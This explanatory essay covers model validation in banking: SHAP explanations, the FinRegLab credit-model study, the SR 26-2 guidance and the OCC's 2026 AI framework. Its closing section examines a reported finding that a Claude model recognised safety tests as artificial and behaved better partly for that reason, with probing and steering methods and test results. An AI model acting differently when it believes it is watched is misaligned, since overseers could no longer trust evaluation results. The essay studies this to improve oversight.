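A traditional scorecard adds up points for a short list of facts about an applicant, such as missed payments and the share of available credit already in use. Someone chose each fact, so a validator reviewing conceptual soundness could ask for the reasons. In a boosted tree model, software builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the applicant's data through layers of weighted sums. Developers choose the data and the training method for these models, but the training process finds the relations between the inputs and default. A model might treat a late mortgage payment as worse when the applicant's credit card is near its limit, and no developer could give the reason because none of them made that decision.

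The models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, show how much larger a neural network can be than a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that anyone can inspect. Their logistic regression had 44 inputs and one coefficient for each. Their larger neural network had 652 inputs and two hidden layers. If each hidden layer had 30 nodes, the network contained about 20,500 adjustable numbers.

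Banks had a good reason to want such models anyway, because they ranked borrowers by risk more accurately. When comparing a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, the boosted tree model gave the defaulter the higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

To show that a machine-learning model was sound, banks could list the inputs that most affected its output, and a validator could ask whether the list made sense. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations* that British financial firms in a 2024 survey most often produced such lists with measures of feature importance and a method called SHAP. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory.

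### One applicant, two correct explanations

The Shapley value divides a joint result among the players who produced it. In a credit model, the players are the applicant's features and the result is the model's output. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

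value of feature i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so anyone computing Shapley values has to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several definitions. One fills in the missing features with the values of a reference applicant, called the baseline. Another uses a conditional average, the model's mean output over all the people who share the known features.

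Suppose that a model's output is 10 times income, and that in the data spending always equals income. Measure both from the average, so that the average applicant has an income of 0 and serves as the baseline. Now explain the output for an applicant whose income and spending are both 1:

| Features known | v(S), baseline definition | v(S), conditional definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
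| Spending only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Under the baseline definition, income adds 10 whether it comes before or after spending, and spending adds nothing, so income gets 10 and spending gets 0. Under the conditional definition, whichever feature comes first adds 10, because anyone who knows the applicant's spending also knows her income. Each feature comes first half the time, so each gets 5.

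Both calculations are correct. The baseline definition shows which inputs the model's formula uses, while the conditional definition shows which facts about the applicant carry information about her score. A bank that uses one when it needs the other will draw a false conclusion.

The difference between the definitions matters most when conditions change. Two other models, one that multiplies spending by 10 and one that adds 5 times income to 5 times spending, produce the same scores as the first on the existing data. All three therefore pass or fail every back-test together, and the conditional definition attributes 5 to income and 5 to spending in each. But if an applicant with an income of 1 cuts her spending to 0 in a recession, the models give her scores of 10, 0 and 5. Only the baseline definition would have let a validator distinguish the models in advance.

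Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a small model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional definition gave some of the credit to the other seven. A forbidden variable that a lender has removed from its model could therefore reappear in the explanation. The baseline definition can mislead in the other direction. If the model uses only spending, this definition gives income no credit, although spending reveals income exactly.

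It also has the practical weakness of running the model on people who don't exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example that mixing ages and driving licences at random produces licensed drivers under 16. The result also depends on the baseline. In the income example, using a baseline of 2 instead of 0 changes income's share from 10 to −10, because the applicant now earns less than the reference person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this dependence as a fault only when researchers fail to state their baseline or present one answer as the only correct one. The same standard would be sensible for validation reports.

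The conditional definition also has a weakness. Adding a third column that copies spending gives each of the three columns 3.3, so income's share falls by a third although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this problem and finds no obvious rule for when two related features should count as separate players.

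Researchers have not settled on one definition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional averages are the wrong way to drop a feature, and that SHAP's software often gives reasonable answers because it departs from its stated theory. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues, more usefully, that the choice depends on the purpose. Conditional averages suit someone who is using the model to study the world, while someone who wants to know what the model does should use unconditional ones. A validator nearly always wants to know what the model does, though she may also want the conditional figures when she suspects that one variable is standing in for another.

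Even with the definition settled, nobody can work through every set of features for a large model. With 652 features there are 2^652 sets, a number with 197 digits. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a version of SHAP made for tree models computes the values efficiently. It uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling the sets. For a large neural network, software usually samples a tiny fraction of the sets, and two analysts who sample differently can get different lists.

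### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, to test explanation tools. They used the records of about 650,000 Americans who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. On these records they trained a logistic regression, a large neural network, a small neural network with 44 inputs, and a boosted tree model with 652 inputs to predict serious default within two years.

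Seven technology companies applied their own tools to these models, and the researchers added some free ones. In the part of the study on model risk management, each tool had to list the ten features that mattered most to a model's overall behaviour. Six of the eleven lists came from versions of SHAP. Three came from permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become. One came from LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, and one came from a counterfactual method, which searches for the smallest change that would alter a decision.

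The researchers first tested fidelity, meaning whether the ten features the tool chose actually drove the model. They changed all ten in the direction that should lower the risk of default and measured how far the model's prediction fell. They then did the same with ten random features, and with the ten features most closely correlated with the tool's choices. The correlated features are much harder to beat. If a tool picks 60-day mortgage arrears when the model relies on 90-day arrears, it will easily outperform the random features but not the correlated ones. Researchers could also use this comparison to test a claim that an AI model uses a particular internal feature.

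Of the 16 answers based on SHAP, 14 beat both comparisons. The two failures were among the six answers for the boosted tree model. Permutation importance worked on the logistic regression, but only one of its three versions passed on each of the complex models. LIME and counterfactuals did worse than randomly picked features on the logistic regression. Changing ten features moved the complex models' predictions much less than the logistic regression's. The complex models spread their reliance over hundreds of inputs, so a correct list of ten can leave out most of what such a model does.

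Changing ten features at once in the fidelity test can create an applicant unlike any real person. The researchers tried to fix this by finding the most similar real applicant in each case, but the matches were poor and they dropped the step. The test therefore measures how the model's formula responds to inputs, some of which describe impossible applicants. A tool could correctly report conditional Shapley values, which measure something different, and still fail the test.

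The researchers then tested consistency by counting how many of the ten features two tools had in common:

| Pairs of answers | Simple models | Complex models | Complex models, features grouped by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 6.8 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Two versions of SHAP | 8.5 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Two versions of permutation importance | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| LIME and counterfactuals | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
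| Random choice (calculated) | 2.3 | 0.2 | not available |

The tools shared only two features out of ten on the complex models, but the raw counts exaggerate the difference between simple and complex models. Two random lists of ten would share 2.3 features on average if drawn from the simple models' 44 features, and only 0.15 if drawn from the complex models' 652. The tools thus agreed about three times as often as chance on the simple models and thirteen times as often on the complex ones. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to near-duplicates, such as arrears of 30, 60 and 90 days, and agreement rose sharply when they grouped features by type. However, broader groups also make accidental agreement more likely. The features that different tools chose for the complex models had an average correlation of 25%, modestly higher than the 17% for random pairs.

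A single ranking of the variables in a complex model is therefore fragile. If 60-day arrears come third and 90-day arrears ninth, the gap is probably an accident of how the explanation tool was set up. A bank's validator can put more trust in a statement that mortgage arrears as a group matter a lot.

The last test was closest to a validator's daily work. The researchers applied the models to people from 2010 and 2015 and asked whether each tool's ten features explained how the predictions had changed. They resampled the original data so that only those ten features shifted, then measured how much of the change reappeared. On the simple models, SHAP's features reproduced 91% of the change in the average prediction, against 4% for random features. On the complex models, SHAP's features reproduced 147%, which suggests that other features offset part of their effect. LIME and counterfactuals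 reproduced only 11% to 18%. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary that all the tools could identify the sources of change, but their detailed results contradict this.

Explaining a loss of accuracy was harder. A general list of important features is a poor substitute for investigating the particular problem. SHAP's features explained about a quarter of the decline in the complex models' ability to rank borrowers, while methods built to compare the two periods explained 71%.

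The researchers did not know which features drove each model, so they could show only that some tools did better than others and better than the comparisons. The companies' data scientists also worked without the names of some features, and none of the models had gone through the repeated revision that a bank would require. JPMorgan Chase was among the study's funders. A bank can partly make up for not knowing what drives a model by testing its tool on one whose formula it knows, such as the model in the income example. The result would show whether the tool describes the formula (10 and 0) or the data (5 and 5).

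### What supervisors concluded

The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners covered explainability, which SR 11-7 did not mention. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, the handbook defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and what the outcomes are. Examiners were to check whether a bank considered explainability when it rated a model's risk. The handbook also required determining whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use when its conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate.

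Tying the standard to the model's use was sensible, since a bank needs to know more about a model that approves mortgages than about one that sorts its mail. Defining explainability by what staff understand is riskier, because people can feel they understand a model after reading a plausible but false explanation. The handbook is no longer in force, and SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, mentions "interpretability measures".

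*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its four authors' own views, lists the main faults of explanation methods. An explanation may misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for other groups of people. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and someone can manipulate a model so that its explanations look harmless. The paper adds that a large language model's written reasoning may resemble a person's without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

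The paper also points out an irony in risk-based supervision. Opaque models are rated high-risk and therefore get closer scrutiny, which requires the explanations that opaque models lack. Supervisors have dealt with this differently. SR 11-7 let banks use other tests when a vendor kept its model secret, while the United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a vendor's model as unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

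Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that a bank should justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in various scenarios. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanation if it performs clearly and significantly better. In return, the bank would often test the stability of the model's outputs, sometimes through outsiders, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. It would also install circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly if serious flaws appeared.

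The paper suggests tighter limits on models that determine a bank's required capital. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain kinds of loans, or set a stricter floor under the capital requirement such a model can produce. This precaution is reasonable because German banks' own models understated defaults when a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

These safeguards are weaker for credit than they first appear. Defaults may take two years to occur, so a circuit breaker would have to respond to unusual applicants or scores instead. A bank also can't switch off its lending model unless it has another one ready. The obvious candidate is the simpler model it rejected, which the bank would have to keep up to date.

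### Interpretable models or strong outcome tests

Some researchers would avoid the problem by requiring models that people can read directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that methods such as SHAP and LIME can misrepresent the model they are supposed to explain. An explanation much simpler than the model must leave something out, and the validator doesn't know what. A short decision tree avoids this because the model is its own explanation.

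Those who accept opaque models reply that a ban would reduce accuracy, which in lending means more bad loans and more good applicants turned away. They would rather judge a model by its results. The FinRegLab study gives them some support. When the researchers applied their own models to the 2010 and 2015 data, the complex ones lost 1.4 percentage points of ranking accuracy and the simple ones lost 1.7, so the simple models were no more stable.

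The same study suggests that a credit model can be made easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy. The companies built six models of their own. One used only 20 features and a method designed to be easier to interpret, and another was a boosted tree model in which most features could push the risk in only one direction. The weakest of the six ranked a defaulter as riskier than a good borrower 84.4% of the time, and the best model in the study did so 87.1% of the time, so these two more readable models trailed the best by at most 2.7 percentage points. Both beat the ordinary logistic regression. This is only one data set, and a large lender might care a great deal about 2.7 points, but the result puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants an opaque model.

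Interpretable models are also less transparent than their name suggests. *Managing explanations* cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and even the simple logistic regression had 44 coefficients. Correlated inputs are a problem here too. If spending always equals income, the data cannot determine which of the two should get the weight in a regression. With an interpretable model, though, a validator can see both coefficients, ask why spending is included, and have it removed.

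Outcome tests are strong where a bank has many borrowers, learns the results soon and keeps lending to similar people under similar conditions. They provide little evidence about conditions that have not yet occurred, and no recession began in 2010 or 2015. The three income and spending models would have had identical records until spending fell. A validator with access to the formulas could have told them apart before the bank approved any loans.

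## What US regulators kept and removed in 2026

Since 17 April 2026, American banks have checked their models under SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly. It is about 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve attributed the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

The agencies kept the basic method, in which banks review a model's conceptual soundness, compare its outputs with real outcomes, monitor it in use and subject it to effective challenge. They cut most of the detail about who does this work, how often and with what records. They also left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment.

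| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn inputs into estimates | A "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. Simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it do not count |
| Size threshold | None, though the FDIC's version mostly exempted banks with under $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets, and sometimes to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities |
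| Independence | Validators should generally neither build nor use the model, and have no stake in its passing | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence, with past changes to models as evidence of influence | Depends on expertise, independence and influence, with no mention of past changes as evidence |
| Conceptual soundness | Theory and evidence should justify the design, including against alternatives | The same aim, but interpretability measures or benchmarks may be more practical than a review of theory |
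| Frequency of review | At least once a year, plus full revalidation at some fixed interval | No interval. Timing depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", to support continuity and the tracking of problems |
| Vendor models | Validate them, with more outcome and sensitivity tests if the code is secret | Validate them, monitor them and document any customisation |
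| Non-compliance | No legal penalty, but examiners could criticise weak practices in writing | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |

### Fewer models, ranked by what depends on them

The agencies did not explain how complex a method must be to count as "complex". Their exclusion of rule-based software settles an old argument about whether simple money-laundering monitoring rules are models. A rule that flags three cash deposits just under $10,000 has no statistical theory behind it, so a bank no longer has to treat it as a model. If the bank chose the threshold by statistical analysis, it is less clear whether the exclusion applies.

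The exclusion of simple arithmetic is riskier. In 2011 the agencies singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to error, but SR 26-2 mentions them only as an example of what to exclude. The spreadsheet mistake in JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model, dividing by a sum instead of an average, was simple arithmetic. The whole set of spreadsheets would still count as a model under the new definition, but a bank could argue that the sheet containing the error would not, because it only calculated daily price changes.

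For the models that remain, SR 26-2 gives banks a way to decide how much checking each one needs. The bank first considers the model's materiality, which is determined by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, needs more assumptions or has weaker data.

A bank might use one model to forecast losses on $50 billion of mortgages and another to forecast calls to its help desk. The mortgage model has a large exposure and helps the bank manage a financial risk, so it deserves a rigorous review. The bank can declare the help-desk model immaterial and then only has to keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

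This is a good answer to the complaint that banks spent as much effort on trivial models as on important ones. But banks rate their own models, and the ratings can go out of date quickly. JPMorgan's credit derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion to $157 billion in fifteen months, so a rating from the start of that period would have been out of date by the end.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general, as it stood in 2011, to adverse *financial* consequences. If a credit model rejects creditworthy applicants, most of the harm falls on the applicants. A bank could leave that harm to its fair-lending lawyers instead of its validators, although the lost business is also a financial cost to the bank.

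### Rigour without a required structure

The agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's case supports this view, because its reviewers approved a faulty model even though they did not report to the traders.

SR 11-7 did not treat organizational structure as enough either, and told outsiders to look chiefly for a record of cases in which validators got a model changed. SR 26-2 omits that test, along with the suggestion that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, and want challengers with enough standing to bring about changes.

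An examiner can check a reporting line in an afternoon, but judging rigour requires reading the reviews and understanding the models. The agencies were right that an organisation chart proves little, but their case for dropping it would have been stronger if they had kept the test based on changed models. That test is nearly as easy to apply, and a bank would find it much harder to satisfy with a chart alone.

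SR 26-2 also loosens the rules for models that a bank has not finished validating. The bank should still tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely, which were the most useful parts of the old rule. But the agencies now give "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is finished, and JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office could easily have claimed such a need in January 2012.

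The agencies also removed the firm 2011 rule on keeping seriously deficient models out of use. They now say only that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" when a model fails.

### Interpretability measures as evidence

Developers of boosted trees and neural networks often cannot give a theoretical reason for what their models learned. SR 26-2 therefore allows that reviewing theory may suit some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. The agencies named no specific measures and did not explain how a bank should check one.

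A developer could now offer a SHAP list of the ten most important features as evidence that a boosted tree model is sound. But the FinRegLab study found that different versions of SHAP can disagree widely about a complex model, so a validator would need to know which version produced the list and whether another version gives similar results. The agencies ask for critical analysis of the quality of developmental evidence. A careful bank would apply that analysis to the explanation as well as the model, though a bank could also accept the list without checking it.

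A deeper problem with using an explanation in place of theory is that it doesn't give a validator grounds to expect a relation to keep holding when conditions change, as theory does. A feature list describes what the model does with its inputs, and even a perfectly accurate one cannot show that those inputs will still predict default in a recession. To show that, the validator needs an economic argument or data from an earlier recession.

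The same distinction applies to a language model. Even if tests on one set of sentences give evidence that a layer represents whether a sentence is true, the representation may work differently on other kinds of sentences.

### What examiners can still criticise

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never back-tested its assumption about how long depositors will stay. Under SR 26-2, she cannot criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC added in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. She would therefore have to argue that the missing back-test endangers the bank.

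This is a small legal change, because it follows from the Federal Reserve's 2021 regulation on guidance and the other two agencies' equivalent regulations, which SR 26-2 cites. But the sentence is now in the guidance itself, where nearly all banks will notice it and any bank can cite it.

The agencies were also narrowing examiners' powers more generally. In 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would raise the standard for issuing matters requiring attention. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* explains that the new standard would still be lower than the one for a formal enforcement action. Examiners could use their judgment about which problems deserved a finding, but could not impose their own views on how to manage the bank. The proposal relied on the term "material harm" without defining it precisely. A later administration would find the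 rule harder to reverse than guidance because it would be a regulation.

Supporters of the change wanted examiners to concentrate on financial risks and spend less time on process and documentation. They can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

The same bank also shows the danger of requiring examiners to show material harm. In January 2022, when its managers first discussed with supervisors assuming that deposits would stay longer, nothing had yet gone wrong. An examiner held to that standard would have had to argue from the weakness of the assumption and the likely path of interest rates. She could have done so, but it is easiest to describe a model fault as harmful after the loss, when the finding comes too late. How much room an examiner would have to act earlier depends on how the agencies interpret "material harm", which is undefined.

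The OCC went further for community banks. From January 2026, it removed every examination requirement for them set by its own policy rather than by law or regulation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). Examiners would instead tailor their work to each bank's size and risks.

When examiners review banks less often, the banks' own staff have to do more of the checking. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported warnings from risk managers that the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors and could compromise the auditors' independence. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors still check whether model risk management works, but they are employees of the bank. Cuts to supervisory staff, which Mondaq's review also describes, have left the agencies with fewer experienced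 examiners to check the auditors' work.

### Seven months without guidance on generative AI

The agencies' only stated reason for excluding generative and agentic AI was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". So the guidance covers a boosted tree model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads their applications and recommends a decision, even if the bank relies on both equally. The agencies expected each bank to use its existing risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded models.

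On 1 May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed that the new model risk guidance applied only to traditional models and basic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that she called for assessing whether the agency's AI guidance was "fit for the future" and expected other governance practices to help banks adopt generative AI.

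In April the OCC promised that the agencies would soon issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI. They had not yet issued it in May, when the law firm Goodwin discussed the plan in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Six months later, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, listed the April guidance and a framework that state bank supervisors published in September in its summary of the regulatory background, but no request for information. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agencies had not issued one by mid-November.

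### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. Following an executive order from the same autumn, the OCC uses the term for what the government had previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise" and "potential", and not for a machine more intelligent than people. The OCC (2026) disclosed in the framework that it had prepared the document with help from such a system, and that a human had reviewed and approved it.

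The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC grouped under six pillars. Two of the components appear under two pillars each:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
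| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 would not count the rule-based agent as a model if it were not based on statistical theory.

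Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much autonomy the system has and whether staff can explain its outputs. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances.

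The OCC also suggested that a bank write down a system's purpose in testable terms instead of describing its capabilities in general. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This rule is valuable because a good result can come from luck, and staff will otherwise have little reason to investigate it.

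### Testing a system that keeps changing

Traditional validation assesses a particular model on a particular date. The OCC recognised that this may not be enough for systems that can answer the same question differently each time, or that a vendor can update without the bank's involvement. Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks' Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC therefore encourages tests for changing behaviour, invented facts, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts.

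National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the fullest account of the assurance pillar. It lists tests including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and having another language model grade the answers. Grading by a second model is practical for thousands of answers, but the grader needs validation too, because two language models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A bank could check the grader by having people grade a sample of the same answers and measuring how often they disagree with it.

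Monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Rare failures are much harder to measure because random samples tend to miss them, as they do with money laundering. If an agent sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong account, a test of 500 typical payments has a 61% chance of showing no mistakes.

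The bank would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Red-teaming can improve these odds by concentrating on difficult cases, but the failure rate in those tests doesn't indicate the failure rate in ordinary use. A bank needs both red-teaming and tests of ordinary use, and has to report the results separately.

The framework is firmer about human oversight than about validation. The OCC distinguished between a person who approves each action before it happens and one who watches a running system and can step in. Either may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action or halt the system, which is close to what the 2011 guidance meant by competence and influence. The OCC also warned that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. For example, a clerk who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

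The OCC was less prescriptive about independence. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to the possible consequences of using a system, how fast the system changes and how much the bank depends on a vendor. More consequential uses may warrant more independent validation, but the OCC set no minimum.

The framework also creates no supervisory expectations. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, to treat AI as a separate category of risk or to set a separate risk appetite for it. Mayer Brown calls the wording "largely permissive", with references to what banks "may" document or "could" consider.

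Banks will probably prepare for the framework anyway. The National Law Review article, like the other law firms' alerts, advises them to consider whether their existing controls address the framework's themes. Examiners will bring the document to meetings, which will be easier for banks that have already thought about its sixteen components. The OCC's cautious wording makes banks less likely to mistake guidance for a requirement, as some did with yearly validation, but bankers learn what supervisors want mainly from examiners' questions.

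### Whether leaving AI out was right

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to stop applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models, because doing so created uncertainty that slowed even careful projects. It also argues that they were wrong to put nothing in its place, because examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, and the bank would have no guidance on what a good answer looks like. The article compares SR 26-2 with SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued as guidance but GAO classed as a rule in 2019.

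The first part of this argument is convincing for some of the 2011 text. A back-test needs a numerical forecast, and a language model that answers customers' questions does not make one. A bank that rents the model from a vendor usually cannot inspect its training data. Other parts would have applied easily to language models, because a bank can still state the model's purpose, record its limitations, have someone outside the project test it and give that person the power to stop it. The agencies could have kept those requirements and dropped the rest.

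SR 11-7 was not itself binding, which qualifies the complaint that nothing binding replaced it. Banks lost a shared description of good practice that supervisors endorsed. The November framework restores some of that description for examiners at one of the three agencies, but the OCC explicitly declined to make it an expectation.

British and Canadian supervisors include AI in their general guidance on models. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Under the statement, these banks should consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when they assess its complexity, and independent validation remains one of the five principles. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline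 E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. From that date, a Canadian bank with an American subsidiary will have to apply model risk management to a language model in Canada, while the main American guidance on model risk excludes language models.

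## A validation review of one interpretability claim

SR 26-2 accepts interpretability measures as evidence but does not specify how to check them. SR 11-7 had set out a review that a validator could apply to almost any quantitative tool, and a researcher can use the same steps to check a claim about an AI model's internals.

A suitable claim appears in the system card for Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic reported that the model had increasingly come to represent safety tests as artificial, and that this was one reason it behaved well in them. If that is right, the test results overstate how well the model will behave outside tests.

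### How researchers read and change activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Real layers use thousands of numbers per token, but an invented layer with two is enough to show the main methods. Suppose the first number averages 3 on prompts from safety tests and 1 on ordinary prompts, while the second averages 1 on both.

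A probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number:

score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + b

With weights of 1 and 0 and b = −2, the average test prompt scores 1 and the average ordinary prompt scores −1, so a positive score means "test". The researcher still doesn't know what the first number represents. If her test prompts were also longer than the ordinary ones, that number might represent length, and the probe would sort her examples just as well.

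A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labelled examples, to represent activations as a few active features from a long list and to rebuild the activations from those features. A layer of 1,000 numbers might get 64,000 features, with only 32 active for any one token. Someone then has to work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it. With tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have another language model write the labels.

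Steering changes the activations while the model runs. In the two-number layer, the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones is 2 and 0. If the researcher subtracts that difference from a test prompt's activations, they become 1 and 1, and every later layer receives what it would receive from an ordinary prompt. If the model then behaves differently, she has evidence that those numbers influence its behaviour. A probe alone can't provide that evidence, because a model may carry information it never uses.

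### Why the measuring tool is also a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC never discussed probes, so whether a probe was a model under their 2011 definition is a matter of interpretation. On a plain reading it was, because the definition included statistical methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A probe takes activations as input, applies fitted weights to them and produces a score. It also has the reporting component that banks had to validate, because somebody turns the score into a sentence such as "the model recognises that this is a test".

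A probe fits SR 11-7's definition of a model even if it is only a measuring instrument. Value-at-risk is also only a measurement, and it was among the models that banks validated most heavily. A sparse autoencoder fits the definition too, and if a language model labels its features, that language model also needs checking. Steering is an experiment rather than an estimate, and it resembles the sensitivity analysis that validators ran on bank models. However, the steering direction usually comes from a probe, an autoencoder or a comparison of prompts, so faults in these can affect the experiment.

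Both the probe and the AI model therefore need validation. If a probe finds no sign of deception, the AI model may be honest or the probe may be broken, and more tests of the AI model won't show which. Because the Federal Reserve and OCC excluded only generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the guidance could cover a probe that a bank uses to monitor its customer chatbot but not the chatbot itself.

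### What Anthropic claimed, and for what purpose

Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for the features whose activation had grown most on its safety tests. Several concerned fake or fictional content. Anthropic reported that the model's "internal representations of evaluation scenarios as artificial grew stronger over training".

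It then used steering to suppress 14 directions that it suspected of representing or supporting this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, much as in the two-number example.

Three of the tests were scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic calls such acts misaligned:

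| Test | Normal responses that called it a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that the model's ability to recognise tests explained part, but not all, of its improvement over earlier Claude models on certain tests. Fortune (2025) quoted Apollo Research, an outside AI research organisation that tested the model, as saying it couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

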